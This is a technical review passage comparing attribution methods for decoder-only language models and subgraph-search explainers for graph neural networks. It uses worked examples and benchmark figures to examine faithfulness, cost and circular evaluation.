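A generative language model makes a prediction for every token it writes, whereas a text classifier makes one per text. Decoder-only models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen compute each token's vector from that token and the ones before it. At each step, they produce a logit for every token in the vocabulary, pick the next token and add it to the text. To explain an answer in terms of the prompt, a researcher has to decide which of these predictions to explain and what to do with the tokens the model wrote.

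### One token, two tokens or a whole answer

The simplest target is the logit of one next token, but the softmax depends only on differences between logits. If removing a word lowers every logit by 3, the next-token probabilities stay the same, yet occlusion still gives the word a score of 3.

A contrastive target avoids this by taking the logit of the chosen token minus the logit of an alternative. This difference is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Suppose a model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and we want to know why it didn't choose "Lyon". Occlusion might give these scores:

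| Word removed | Fall in the "Paris" logit | Fall in the "Lyon" logit | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| capital | 2 | −1 | 3 |

"France" has the higher score for "Paris" alone because it makes any French city more likely, but "capital" has the higher contrastive score because it makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Lyon". The subtraction also works for gradient-times-input, since the gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients.

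For a whole answer, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, use the log-probability of a stored answer y after a prompt x:

F(x; y) = sum over all answer tokens of log p( token | x, earlier answer tokens )

To measure the effect of particular words in the prompt, researchers run the model on the same stored answer twice, once after the original prompt and once after a prompt with those words masked, and compare F, the total over all steps of the answer. For gradient-times-input, the signed scores from all steps add up to exactly the score for F, which a single backward pass can compute. Taking absolute values at each step before adding makes effects accumulate when they should cancel between steps.

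### Removing words from a prompt

Occlusion needs one forward pass per prompt token, and prompts can contain whole documents. Huang and Chan (2026) timed several methods on IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. Gradient-times-input took 0.63 seconds per review. Value Zeroing, a method similar to occlusion that zeroes one token's representation at a time, took 45.2 seconds.

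In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) try to estimate every occlusion score with fewer passes. They mask each token gradually in the attention layers, using a setting that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (removed). The effect of removing a token is then a slope plus curvature terms, as in the earlier expansion of occlusion.

One backward pass gives the exact slopes for all tokens, but slopes alone can underestimate the effect of a deletion, a known weakness of gradients. The algorithm also estimates curvature terms by differentiating the gradient along random directions. Each direction gives a noisy estimate for every token at once, and the algorithm averages over several directions. If the terms shrink fast enough, the number of evaluations depends on the required accuracy and does not grow with prompt length. Each evaluation takes more compute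 than an ordinary forward pass. The experiments cover one small retrieval task on Llama-3.2-1B.

None of these methods works on a model that users can reach only through an interface that returns text. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues address this case in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026). They train a separate network on many prompts and answers to predict which prompt sentences influenced an answer. They describe the network's scores as observational because the network does not model causes.

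Another problem is that a model may write a very different answer when a prompt word is removed. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct a text labelled "Passage" and asked when the Cassini space probe was launched. The answer contained the right year, 1997, but was garbled. When they changed the label to "Sentence", the model gave a coherent answer. In a broader test, they replaced prompt tokens with likely alternatives and generated the answers again. The model reproduced its original answer word for word less often when the replaced token had a high attribution score.

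The log-probability of the stored answer falls in such cases, but the fall doesn't show what the model would write instead. The score could be the same whether the model would now paraphrase the original answer or contradict it.

### Six models and seven prompts

Shilpika and colleagues also propose a form of occlusion that needs no baseline. It compares the probability of the answer after the full prompt with its average probability when the token in one position is unknown:

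score = log [ p(answer | full prompt) / p(answer | prompt with one token unknown) ]

The average runs over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by how likely each is given the rest of the prompt. Suppose the answer has a probability of 0.4 with the original word and 0.1 with the only plausible alternative, and the rest of the prompt makes the original word 60 per cent likely. The average is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.28, so the score is log(0.4 / 0.28), or about 0.36. A word that the rest of the prompt already implies scores close to zero. Each position takes one pass per vocabulary entry, so with GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens, a 40-token prompt needs about two million passes.

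They compared this score with gradient-times-input, occlusion, LIME, ReAGent and gradient SHAP. ReAGent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives from a second language model, and gradient SHAP averages gradients at points between a baseline and the input. They used seven short prompts and six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The tests were comprehensiveness, sufficiency, a deletion curve and infidelity, which is the squared error in predicting the effect of random changes to the prompt from the attribution scores.

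Shilpika and colleagues conclude that their score was better than the others or close to them in most cases. However, their deletion test replaces tokens with other tokens, which resembles how their own score is defined. The study also provides little evidence on how gradient-times-input compares with occlusion, because it plots the results without ranking the two and uses only seven prompts. They could not get ReAGent to run on the Llama model.

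### Soft deletion and the number of words kept

Huang and Chan ran a larger comparison and found a fault in soft deletion, a popular scoring method that Zhao and Aletras proposed in 2023 in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*. Soft deletion removes words at random, with probabilities that depend on their attribution scores, so a test does not have to remove all the top-scoring words at once. The attribution scores must lie between 0 and 1.

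For soft sufficiency, the test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and sets the embeddings of the remaining words to zero. It measures how far the next-token probabilities move from those for the full text, and divides this by how far they move when every embedding is zero. Soft sufficiency is 1 minus that ratio, with a minimum of 0. For soft comprehensiveness, the test removes each word with a probability equal to its score, and the score for the test is the ratio itself. Higher is better for both, whereas lower is better for ERASER's sufficiency.

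The fault is that a method can do well simply by giving high scores to everything. Take a four-word review in which "superb" accounts for 70 per cent of the prediction and the other words for 10 per cent each. One method singles out "superb", while the other gives every word the same high score:

| | Accurate method | Uninformative method |
|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.81, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.81, 0.81, 0.81, 0.81 |
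| Expected number of words kept | 0.84 | 3.24 |
| Soft sufficiency | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Corrected scores | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Expected number of words kept | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Corrected soft sufficiency | 0.66 | 0.30 |

The uninformative method scores better at first because it keeps nearly four times as many words. Soft comprehensiveness gives the same numbers in this additive example because the uninformative method removes more words in that test.

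The correction raises every score to a positive power α, which keeps the scores in the same order. It sets α separately for each method and text so that the corrected scores average to a fixed share π. In the example, π is 0.3, and α is 0.5 for the accurate method and about 5.7 for the other. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and take the area under the resulting curve.

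The correction substantially changed the ranking of methods on IMDB. Before it, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 words on average and came second of eight methods in soft sufficiency, at 0.132. Gradient-times-input kept 19 words and scored 0.086. Attention kept 17 words and Value Zeroing kept 8, and they took the last two places. After the correction, attention and Value Zeroing took the top two places and random scores came last. The same was true of the corrected results for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

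### Gradient-times-input against Value Zeroing

Gradient-times-input and Value Zeroing had almost the same corrected soft sufficiency, averaged over three classification and two text-generation datasets. The values were 0.504 and 0.495 on one model, compared with 0.427 for random scores, and 0.467 and 0.463 on the other, compared with 0.365. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words.

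Corrected soft comprehensiveness is harder to interpret. Gradient-times-input scored higher than Value Zeroing on one model (0.878 to 0.766) and lower on the other (0.493 to 0.516). Its lead on the first model comes entirely from BoolQ, where removing words by its scores changed the output more than twice as much as blanking the whole text. Without BoolQ, Value Zeroing scores higher on that model, 0.57 to 0.55. On Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gradient-times-input scored 0.372, Value Zeroing 0.378 and random scores 0.377, so neither method was distinguishable from chance.

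Huang and Chan also ran ordinary tests that remove or restore 5 per cent of the tokens at a time and record how often the predicted class differs from the original. In the table, higher scores are better when removing tokens and lower scores are better when restoring them.

| Model and dataset | Removal, gradient-times-input | Removal, Value Zeroing | Removal, random | Restoring, gradient-times-input | Restoring, Value Zeroing | Restoring, random |
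|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, IMDB | 0.193 | 0.262 | 0.177 | 0.129 | 0.083 | 0.172 |
| Llama, SST-2 | 0.306 | 0.346 | 0.287 | 0.202 | 0.175 | 0.258 |
| Llama, BoolQ | 0.296 | 0.249 | 0.229 | 0.101 | 0.190 | 0.209 |
| Mistral, IMDB | 0.195 | 0.242 | 0.189 | 0.107 | 0.097 | 0.185 |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 0.284 | 0.349 | 0.290 | 0.212 | 0.190 | 0.265 |
| Mistral, BoolQ | 0.302 | 0.258 | 0.234 | 0.108 | 0.197 | 0.223 |

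For both models and on both tests, Value Zeroing did better on the two sets of film reviews, and gradient-times-input did better on BoolQ's questions about longer passages. Value Zeroing scores tokens by blanking them, much as the tests do, so its lead on the reviews may be partly circular. This similarity doesn't explain why gradient-times-input did better on BoolQ.

Gradient saliency scored about the same as gradient-times-input on most of these measures, whereas on BERT it had been far better at finding planted tokens. Layer normalisation may cause less cancellation in the newer architectures. But soft deletion does not allow negative scores, so the comparison may not have tested the signed version of gradient-times-input that failed on BERT.

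Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, multiplies gradients by the vectors that attention passes between tokens. It had the best average soft comprehensiveness on all three models. For each model and dataset, they chose how many layers to include based on Grad-ELLM's score on the same measures, which gave it an advantage over methods with fixed settings.

### Propagation rules for transformers

AttnLRP, the modified backward pass that beat plain gradient-times-input on image transformers, had a less clear advantage on text. Liang and colleagues tested it on the language model Qwen3-8B with 13 retrieval and reasoning tasks. The deletion test removes prompt tokens in order of their scores and measures the area under the curve of the stored answer's probability, so a lower area is better. AttnLRP did better than a perturbation method related to occlusion on seven tasks and worse on six. It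 did better on mathematics, on retrieving eight items and on all four tasks that involved following variable assignments. The perturbation method did better on retrieving two or four items and on two sets of questions that require combining facts.

This comparison did not include gradient-times-input, so it doesn't show whether AttnLRP improves on the plain gradient in language models. FlashTrace, which follows influence through the tokens of the answer, beat AttnLRP on every task.

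DeltaTrace, Liang and colleagues' own method, had the lowest area on 10 of the 13 tasks. It runs the model on the original prompt and on a copy with end-of-sequence tokens in place of all the words to be scored. During the backward pass, it replaces each operation's slope with the average slope between the two runs. For the earlier example x(1.5 − x) at x = 1, this gives 0.5, the same as occlusion, whereas gradient-times-input gives −0.5.

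When a product ab goes from 0 × 0 to 1 × 1, DeltaTrace scores each factor by multiplying its change by the average of the other factor, so each gets 0.5. The scores therefore add up to the effect of masking all the words together. Computing them takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

DeltaTrace also did well on a planted-evidence test, which checked whether the 10 per cent of tokens ranked highest covered sentences inserted into a long text. It recovered 6 to 24 percentage points more of the inserted text than FlashTrace did. In the deletion test, it ranked tokens by signed scores, so that supporting words could be removed first.

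### Following influence through intermediate reasoning

A model that writes out its reasoning uses its own earlier sentences as input. Suppose a prompt contains "Tom has 3 boxes of 4 apples" and "He eats 2", and the model writes "He starts with 12 apples" and then "So 10 are left". The last sentence may depend on the first prompt sentence only through the number 12. Removing that prompt sentence but keeping "He starts with 12 apples" may hardly change the probability of "10".

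Most methods for generated text score each generated token against the prompt and add up the results. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that this loses the influence that passes through intermediate sentences. Their framework, CAGE, can use any attribution method:

1. Score every earlier sentence, from the prompt or the answer, for its influence on each generated sentence.
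2. Set negative scores to zero and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1 for each generated sentence.
3. Trace influence back to the prompt by multiplying the scores along every path and adding up the paths.

In the apple example, suppose that 0.9 of the influence on "12 apples" comes from the first prompt sentence and 0.1 from the second, while 0.8 of the influence on "10 are left" comes from "12 apples", 0.2 from the second prompt sentence and none directly from the first. Direct scoring gives the first prompt sentence 0 and the second 0.2. CAGE gives the first 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the second 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

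Walker and Ewetz tested this on mathematics questions with irrelevant sentences inserted between the relevant ones. Coverage is the share of relevant sentences that receive between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the attribution; higher is better. The deletion test replaces prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, and a lower score is better. "Direct" means adding up scores for the prompt alone.

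| Model and base method | Coverage, direct | Coverage, CAGE | Deletion, direct | Deletion, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, integrated gradients | 0.551 | 0.635 | 0.257 | 0.229 |
| Llama 3 3B, perturbation | 0.237 | 0.420 | 0.289 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3 8B, integrated gradients | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.429 | 0.412 |
| Llama 3 8B, perturbation | 0.262 | 0.437 | 0.285 | 0.221 |
| Qwen 3 4B, integrated gradients | 0.382 | 0.414 | 0.310 | 0.297 |
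| Qwen 3 4B, perturbation | 0.191 | 0.442 | 0.238 | 0.184 |
| Qwen 3 8B, integrated gradients | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.204 | 0.196 |
| Qwen 3 8B, perturbation | 0.230 | 0.425 | 0.195 | 0.154 |

CAGE improved every deletion score in the table and most of the coverage scores. The gains were larger for perturbation, which is occlusion applied to whole sentences. With direct scoring, perturbation beat integrated gradients in the deletion test on three of the four models. This is another comparison that may be circular, because perturbation replaces sentences with the same token as the test does. In the coverage test, which deletes nothing, integrated gradients did better on three of the four models.

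Coverage has its own bias, because it penalises a method that correctly gives most of the credit to one sentence. CAGE also discards opposing influences and assumes that influence multiplies along a path, which simplifies what a transformer does. Walker and Ewetz report that allowing negative scores or dropping the rescaling made the explanations substantially less faithful.

### Training a language model to expect masks

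All the deletion tests above run language models on damaged prompts, which can be out-of-distribution. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) proposes to solve this during pretraining, extending the earlier work on mask-trained classifiers. Its model, Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion model, trained to restore tokens that have been replaced with a mask token. The share of tokens masked in training varies randomly from none to all, so a prompt with a word masked at test time is a kind of input the model was trained on.

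They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. Validity means training covered the kind of change the attribution describes, such as masking a word. Agreement means the scores predict the effect of that change to within a stated error. Masked training provides validity but does not guarantee agreement. They define an input token's score as the drop in the output logit when the mask token replaces that token. This is occlusion, so by definition each score matches the effect of masking that one token. The sum of several scores, however, may not match the effect of masking those tokens together.

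The developer, Guide Labs, reports that Steerling-8B scores within about 10 per cent of the benchmark average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. A module that links outputs to human-readable concepts accounts for 4 per cent of the model's parameters. These figures describe the whole design, so it is unclear how much masked training alone affects performance. Developers have to adopt the approach before pretraining, so it does not help with existing models such as Llama or Qwen.

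## Subgraph search in graph networks: GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX

Researchers can score the parts of a graph with gradients or occlusion, much as they score the words of a text, or they can search for a small subgraph that accounts for the prediction. The best-known search methods, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and SubgraphX, appeared between 2019 and 2021. They usually take much more computation than a gradient, and under some conditions GNNExplainer does little more than follow the gradient's sign.

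### Gradients and occlusion on a graph

A node enters a graph network as a feature vector, just as a token enters a text classifier as an embedding, so gradient saliency and gradient-times-input score nodes the same way they score tokens.

Node scores cannot always show which connections mattered. *EiG-Search* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of three nodes joined in a triangle. If all three nodes score highly, the network may have used all three edges or only two of them.

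To score edges, we can multiply every message that crosses an edge by a weight ω, where 1 leaves the graph as it is and 0 removes the edge. Then

edge gradient = slope of f in ω, at ω = 1

edge occlusion = f(G) − f(G without the edge)

An edge's input value is 1 and its baseline is 0, so its gradient equals its gradient-times-input score.

An edge's gradient and occlusion scores can differ even in a linear network. In the earlier row of nodes A–B–C, which hold 1, 0 and 4, each node adds its neighbours' numbers to its own for two rounds. The output is A's final number, 6. If the edge between B and C has weight ω, the output is 2 + 4ω, so the edge's gradient and occlusion scores are both 4. If the edge between A and B has weight ω instead, the output is 1 + 4ω + ω². The gradient at ω = 1 is 4 + 2 = 6, but removing the edge lowers the output from 6 to 1, so the occlusion score is 5.

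The squared term appears because A's own number crosses to B in the first round and returns in the second, so the same weight multiplies it twice. *Faithful Explanations for Deep Graph Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) gives this as the reason for doubting linear explanations of edges. A network of graph convolutions and ReLU units is locally linear in its node features when the edges are fixed, but once it has two or more graph layers, it is generally not locally linear in its edges when the features are fixed.

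Giving the edge a separate weight in each layer removes the difference. With ω₁ in the first layer and ω₂ in the second, the output is 1 + ω₂(4 + ω₁). The gradients are 1 and 5, and removing the edge from either layer alone lowers the output by the same amounts. He and colleagues prove this equality for linear networks of any depth. They also show that the scores of all the edges in one layer add up to the output, and that removing any set of edges from that layer changes the output by the sum of their scores, which is the sensitivity-n property for every n.

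Most real networks contain ReLU units, so the proof does not apply to them directly. He and colleagues extend part of it by assuming that each unit is active independently with the same probability, which makes the network linear on average. Trained networks may not satisfy that assumption, but in He and colleagues' experiments, layer-by-layer gradients and occlusion were also very similar in a four-layer ReLU network.

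### GNNExplainer

Ying and colleagues introduced GNNExplainer in 2019. Its aim is to find the subgraph with the highest mutual information with the prediction, which means the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about what the network will predict. Trying every subgraph is impossible for all but tiny graphs, since 20 edges already allow about a million combinations. GNNExplainer therefore replaces the choice of keeping or dropping each edge with a weight between 0 and 1, and adjusts all the weights together by gradient descent. He and colleagues give the loss that most implementations minimise, which for a single predicted class is

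loss = −log p(predicted class, on the masked graph) + α × (sum of the weights) + β × (average entropy of the weights)

The search works as follows:

1. Give every edge a random number and pass it through the logistic function, so that the weights start at about 0.5 on average.
2. Run the network with each message multiplied by its edge's weight, and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers behind the weights, and move them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
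4. Repeat, typically for about 100 steps, and use the final weights as edge scores. A cut-off turns the scores into a subgraph.

The first term of the loss is lower for masks that keep the predicted class likely. The size penalty, α, pushes every weight down by the same amount, so an edge keeps a high weight only if it helps the prediction enough. The entropy of a weight ω is −ω log ω − (1 − ω) log(1 − ω), which is 0.69 at 0.5, 0.33 at 0.9 and 0 at 0 and 1, so the entropy penalty pushes weights towards 0 or 1. At 0.5 this penalty has no slope, so the other terms determine which way a typical weight moves first, and the entropy term then speeds it up that way.

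Wang and colleagues point out that GNNExplainer maximises the probability of the predicted class, whatever that probability was on the full graph. Its loss therefore doesn't require the subgraph to reproduce the original output. If the network gave a class a probability of 0.60 on the full graph, a subgraph that gives 0.99 has a lower loss than one that gives 0.60. The resulting explanation leaves out whatever in the full graph kept the probability at 0.60.

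The edges that GNNExplainer weights most highly may not be connected to each other. It also fits a new mask for each prediction, so the mask can overfit to the graph being explained.

### PGExplainer

PGExplainer (Luo et al., 2020) has the same objective as GNNExplainer, but it trains one small network on all the edges in a dataset to predict whether an edge is important, instead of fitting a new mask for each graph. To explain a new graph, it runs the trained network once on that graph's edges.

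During training, the masks should come close to either keeping or dropping each edge, but a hard choice has no useful gradient. PGExplainer therefore uses the reparameterisation trick, adding random noise to each edge's score and passing the result through a steep but smooth function. Most of the resulting weights are close to 0 or 1, but a small change in the score still changes the weight slightly, so gradient descent can train the network that produced the score.

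PGExplainer's training saves time only if there are enough graphs to explain. On Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules, Lu and colleagues measured 977 seconds of training and then 0.03 seconds per graph. GNNExplainer needed no training but took 1.44 seconds per graph. At those speeds, PGExplainer takes less total time after about 700 graphs.

PGExplainer shares one predictor across a dataset, which limits what the predictor can learn about any single graph. In tests by Lu and colleagues, PGExplainer did notably well on one combination of molecules and network but had the worst fidelity of all the methods on another. Its training also involves randomness, so two runs can explain the same prediction differently.

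### SubgraphX and Shapley values

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, object that GNNExplainer and PGExplainer score edges separately and then assemble them into a subgraph. Their method, SubgraphX, scores whole connected subgraphs. It needs a way to measure a subgraph's importance and a way to choose which subgraphs to measure.

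For the first, it uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Imagine that the players join a game one at a time in random order, and record how much the payoff rises when a given player joins. The player's Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders. In SubgraphX, the payoff is the predicted probability f, the candidate subgraph S counts as one player, and each of the other nodes is a player of its own. With n players,

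Shapley value of S = sum over all groups C of the other players of [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(C and S) − f(C) ]

where |C| is the number of players in C and the factor with factorials is the probability that exactly the players in C have joined before S.

Suppose there are two other nodes, u and v. The network outputs 0.9 if S or u is present and 0.1 otherwise, so v makes no difference.

| Already present | Probability of this case | Rise when S joins |
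|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 0.8 |
| u | 1/6 | 0 |
| v | 1/6 | 0.8 |
| u and v | 1/3 | 0 |

The Shapley value of S is 0.8/3 + 0.8/6 = 0.4. Removing S from the full graph gives it a score of 0, because u can replace it, while showing the network only S raises the output by 0.8. The Shapley value falls between the two because it averages the effect of S over all the situations in which S might be added or removed. In the example of "superb" and "wonderful", where either word was enough, the Shapley value would give each word half the credit, as integrated gradients did.

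Yuan and colleagues argue that Shapley values guarantee correct and fair explanations because no other rule satisfies four reasonable conditions at once, one of which is that the players' values add up to the total payoff. But these conditions govern how credit is divided within one game, and each candidate subgraph in SubgraphX defines a new game with different players. The conditions therefore don't establish that a subgraph with a higher value in its own game is a better explanation than a subgraph with a lower value in another game.

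To choose which subgraphs to score, SubgraphX uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs:

1. Start with the whole graph or, when explaining a node's label, with that node's computational graph.
2. Consider up to 12 nodes for removal, chosen by how many edges they have. Removing a node also removes its edges, and if the rest falls apart, only the largest piece stays.
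3. Score each resulting subgraph and move to the one with the highest value of Q + λR√N / (1 + c). Here Q is the average reward from earlier visits, R is the subgraph's own score, c is the number of times the search has chosen it, N is the total number of choices made from this point, and λ is a constant that sets how much to explore.
4. Continue until the subgraph is small enough, then add its score to the record of every step on the path.
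5. Repeat for 20 rounds and return the best of the small subgraphs.

The second part of the formula shrinks as c grows, so the search explores rarely tried removals at first and later concentrates on those that have led to high scores.

An exact Shapley value would require running the network on every possible group of players. SubgraphX averages over 100 random groups instead. For a network with L layers, it also counts only nodes within L steps of the candidate as players, because message passing cannot carry information further. Nodes outside the current group stay in the graph with their features set to zero. Even with sampling, scoring 12 candidates can take 2,400 forward passes, because each sample takes two.

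Yuan and colleagues measured the time and the fidelity-plus on 50 molecules from BBBP, with about 25 atoms each:

| Method | Seconds per graph | Fidelity-plus |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search with exact Shapley values | more than 36,000 | – |
| Tree search, sampling from all nodes | 865.4 | 0.53 |
| SubgraphX | 77.8 | 0.55 |
| GNNExplainer | 16.2 | 0.19 |
| PGExplainer | 0.02, after 362 of training | 0.18 |

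The paper describes SubgraphX's fidelity as 300 per cent higher than that of GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, but its score of 0.55 is about three times theirs, or roughly 200 per cent higher. SubgraphX also did better on five of six combinations of dataset and network. PGExplainer was slightly ahead on the sixth, a synthetic node-labelling task.

The advantage is large, but the test favours SubgraphX. One term in the Shapley average is the drop in probability when S is removed while all the other players are present. This is nearly the same as fidelity-plus, so the search partly optimises the score used to evaluate it. The comparison also left out gradients and random subgraphs. In the 2020 survey of graph explanations, random attributions had a fidelity-plus of 0.12 on BBBP. The networks and explanation sizes may have differed, but the figure suggests that 0.19 and 0.18 may not be far above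 chance.

SubgraphX's results also depend on which nodes it considers removing. In a separate test on BBBP that allowed explanations of up to 14 atoms, starting with the least connected atoms gave a fidelity-plus of 0.66 and took 107 seconds per molecule, while starting with the most connected atoms gave 0.61 and took 22 seconds. The method can be too slow to be practical on larger graphs. Wang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it took more than 10 minutes per node on Cora, a network of about 2,700 scientific papers linked by citations.

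### EiG-Search: occlusion followed by a choice of size

SubgraphX always returns one connected piece with at most a fixed number of nodes. Lu and colleagues show why this can be unsuitable with the example of a network that detects whether a molecule contains a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms). Nitrobenzene has one such group, and p-dinitrobenzene has two, on opposite sides of a carbon ring. The best explanation for p-dinitrobenzene is therefore twice as large as the one for nitrobenzene and has two separate pieces. A connected subgraph can include both groups only if it also includes part of the ring.

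EiG-Search selects edges instead of nodes and chooses the size of the explanation separately for each graph. It first scores every edge by the change in output when the edge's weight goes from 1 to 0, divided by the size of the change in the graph. It then ranks the edges and tries the top 2, the top 3 and so on, up to all but one. It returns the set with the highest fidelity-plus minus fidelity-minus. For a graph with 20 edges, this takes 57 forward passes, whereas trying every set of edges would mean testing about a million subgraphs.

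He and colleagues point out that EiG-Search's score for a single edge in an unweighted graph is occlusion. If the graph is undirected, EiG-Search removes both directions of the edge together, which occludes the undirected edge. Lu and colleagues call the score a "linear gradient" and present it as an improvement on gradient methods because it does not vanish when the network is saturated.

The method therefore also has occlusion's problem with redundant evidence. Suppose a network responds as strongly to one nitro group as to two. Breaking any single bond in p-dinitrobenzene leaves at least one group intact, so the output does not change and every edge scores zero. The ranking is then arbitrary, and choosing a good size does not fix it.

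On Mutagenicity, EiG-Search took 0.14 seconds per graph, compared with 1.44 for GNNExplainer and about 420 for SubgraphX. It had the highest combined fidelity on every dataset in the main comparison. As with SubgraphX, this fidelity result is partly circular, because EiG-Search picks its subgraphs by the same measure used in the comparison.

A second experiment removes part of this advantage by choosing the explanation sizes for the other methods in the same way. All of them improved, but EiG-Search remained ahead, so its edge ranking also contributed. That ranking comes from occlusion, so it still has some built-in advantage on a deletion test. Integrated gradients did slightly worse than simpler gradient methods. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because the path from an empty graph to the full one may be a poor choice, and because integrated gradients scores the two directions of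 an edge separately.

### When GNNExplainer follows the sign of the gradient

He et al. work out exactly what GNNExplainer's gradient descent converges to for a network with one linear layer. In this network, the output for a node is a sum with one term per neighbour, and each term is that neighbour's gradient-times-input score. The predicted class becomes more likely as the sum grows, so the best subgraph keeps every edge with a positive score and drops every edge with a negative one.

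Suppose three neighbours contribute 2, 0.2 and −1 to the logit, giving a logit of 1.2 and a probability of 0.77. GNNExplainer, without its penalties, keeps the first two edges, which raises the logit to 2.2 and the probability to 0.90. Its scores approach 1, 1 and 0, so they don't show that the first edge contributes ten times as much as the second, or that the third lowers the logit. The fidelity-minus of this subgraph is 0.77 − 0.90 = −0.13. Lower values rank as better, so it beats a subgraph that reproduces the original probability exactly and scores 0.

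For deeper networks, He and colleagues prove a weaker result about one edge at a time. If the slope of the output in an edge's weight has the same sign at every value between 0 and 1, the best weight for that edge is 1 when the slope is positive and 0 when it is negative. The sign of the edge gradient on the full graph is then enough to determine the best weight. The result leaves out the penalties and holds the other edges fixed, whereas GNNExplainer changes all the weights at once.

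They tested the one-layer result on a task from Faber and colleagues. Each graph has 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are grey, and the network predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. A single linear layer learned the task perfectly. They then compared GNNExplainer with a simple rule that scores an edge 1 if its gradient is above 0.001 and 0 otherwise. The average cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.998.

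On this task, GNNExplainer gave scores near 0 both to grey neighbours, which are irrelevant, and to neighbours of the opposite colour, which count against the prediction. The edge gradients differed between the two. GNNExplainer can also separate them if it runs a second search targeting the opposite class, because it then keeps the edges that count against the original prediction. Subtracting the second set of scores from the first gave a similarity of 0.974 with the raw gradients, but this requires two searches, whereas the gradients require only one backward pass.

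The second test used a four-layer network with ReLU units. In random graphs of 1,000 nodes, 50 nodes were infected, and the network predicted how many steps each node was from the nearest infected one. The similarity between GNNExplainer and the sign rule was 0.85. Some of that similarity would arise by chance, because neither set of scores contains negative numbers. If half of the edges had positive gradients, for instance, random scores between 0 and 1 would have an average similarity of about 0.61 to the rule. The sign of the gradient seems to account for much, but not all, of GNNExplainer's output on this task.

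The condition on the slope often fails when a network labels whole graphs. He and colleagues lowered edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05, in three types of network with one to five layers, and checked whether the gradient changed sign. It did for almost all edges when the networks labelled graphs, but for only a small percentage when they labelled nodes.

The earlier function x(1.5 − x) shows what can go wrong if x is an edge's weight. At a weight of 1, the slope is −0.5, so the sign rule drops the edge. Removing the edge would lower the output by 0.5, so occlusion counts it as support. GNNExplainer starts at a weight of about 0.5, where the slope is positive, and without penalties it would settle at 0.75.

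GNNExplainer's scores nevertheless stayed similar to the sign rule on the real datasets. He and colleagues suggest that its penalties, which favour few edges and weights near 0 or 1, can still lead it to the same choice as the rule. The result is hard to generalise for two reasons. Only the graph classifiers used layer normalisation, so the sign changes may come from this as much as from the task. Some networks had also learned very little. On a set of film-review sentences turned into graphs, two of the deeper ones did no better than guessing.

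### Comparisons with gradients and with random edges

If GNNExplainer mostly recovers the sign of the gradient, plain gradients should be hard to beat. GraphFramEx, a 2022 benchmark by Amara and colleagues, supports this. According to He and colleagues, it found gradient saliency a consistently strong baseline that often outperformed more sophisticated methods. They suggest that GNNExplainer performs worse than gradients on some real datasets because it ignores the gradient's size.

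Wang and colleagues report figures that explain part of the pattern. They change the edges of a graph at random, use each explanation to predict how the output will change, and record the average squared error, so lower values are better. For gradients, the prediction is the sum of each edge's gradient multiplied by the change in its weight. For GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, it is the change in the network's output when the same changes are made to the masked graph. In the "shifted" columns, they change each edge weight by a random amount of up to 0.5, and in the "dropped" columns, they remove each edge with probability one half. BA-Shapes is a synthetic graph with planted house-shaped patterns.

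| Method | BA-Shapes, shifted | BA-Shapes, dropped | Cora, shifted | Cora, dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge gradient | 0.19 | 1.57 | 0.0007 | 0.38 |
| Average gradient from an empty graph | 1.59 | 6.49 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| GNNExplainer, graded weights | 0.28 | 1.35 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GNNExplainer, low-scored edges removed | 0.26 | 1.29 | 3.81 | 0.53 |
| PGExplainer | 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.35 | 0.75 |

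The edge gradient best predicted the effect of shifted weights on both datasets. When whole edges were removed, PGExplainer did best on BA-Shapes and GNNExplainer's graded weights did best on Cora. This fits the definitions, since a gradient describes small changes and a mask comes from a search over large ones. Which family is more faithful depends on which changes the explanation has to predict.

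On Cora, cutting GNNExplainer's graded weights down to a subgraph raised the error from 0.09 to 3.81 for shifted weights. The low-scored edges therefore mattered, although a reader who sees only the final subgraph would assume they did not. The cut made almost no difference on the synthetic BA-Shapes graph, so a benchmark of only synthetic graphs would not have revealed the problem.

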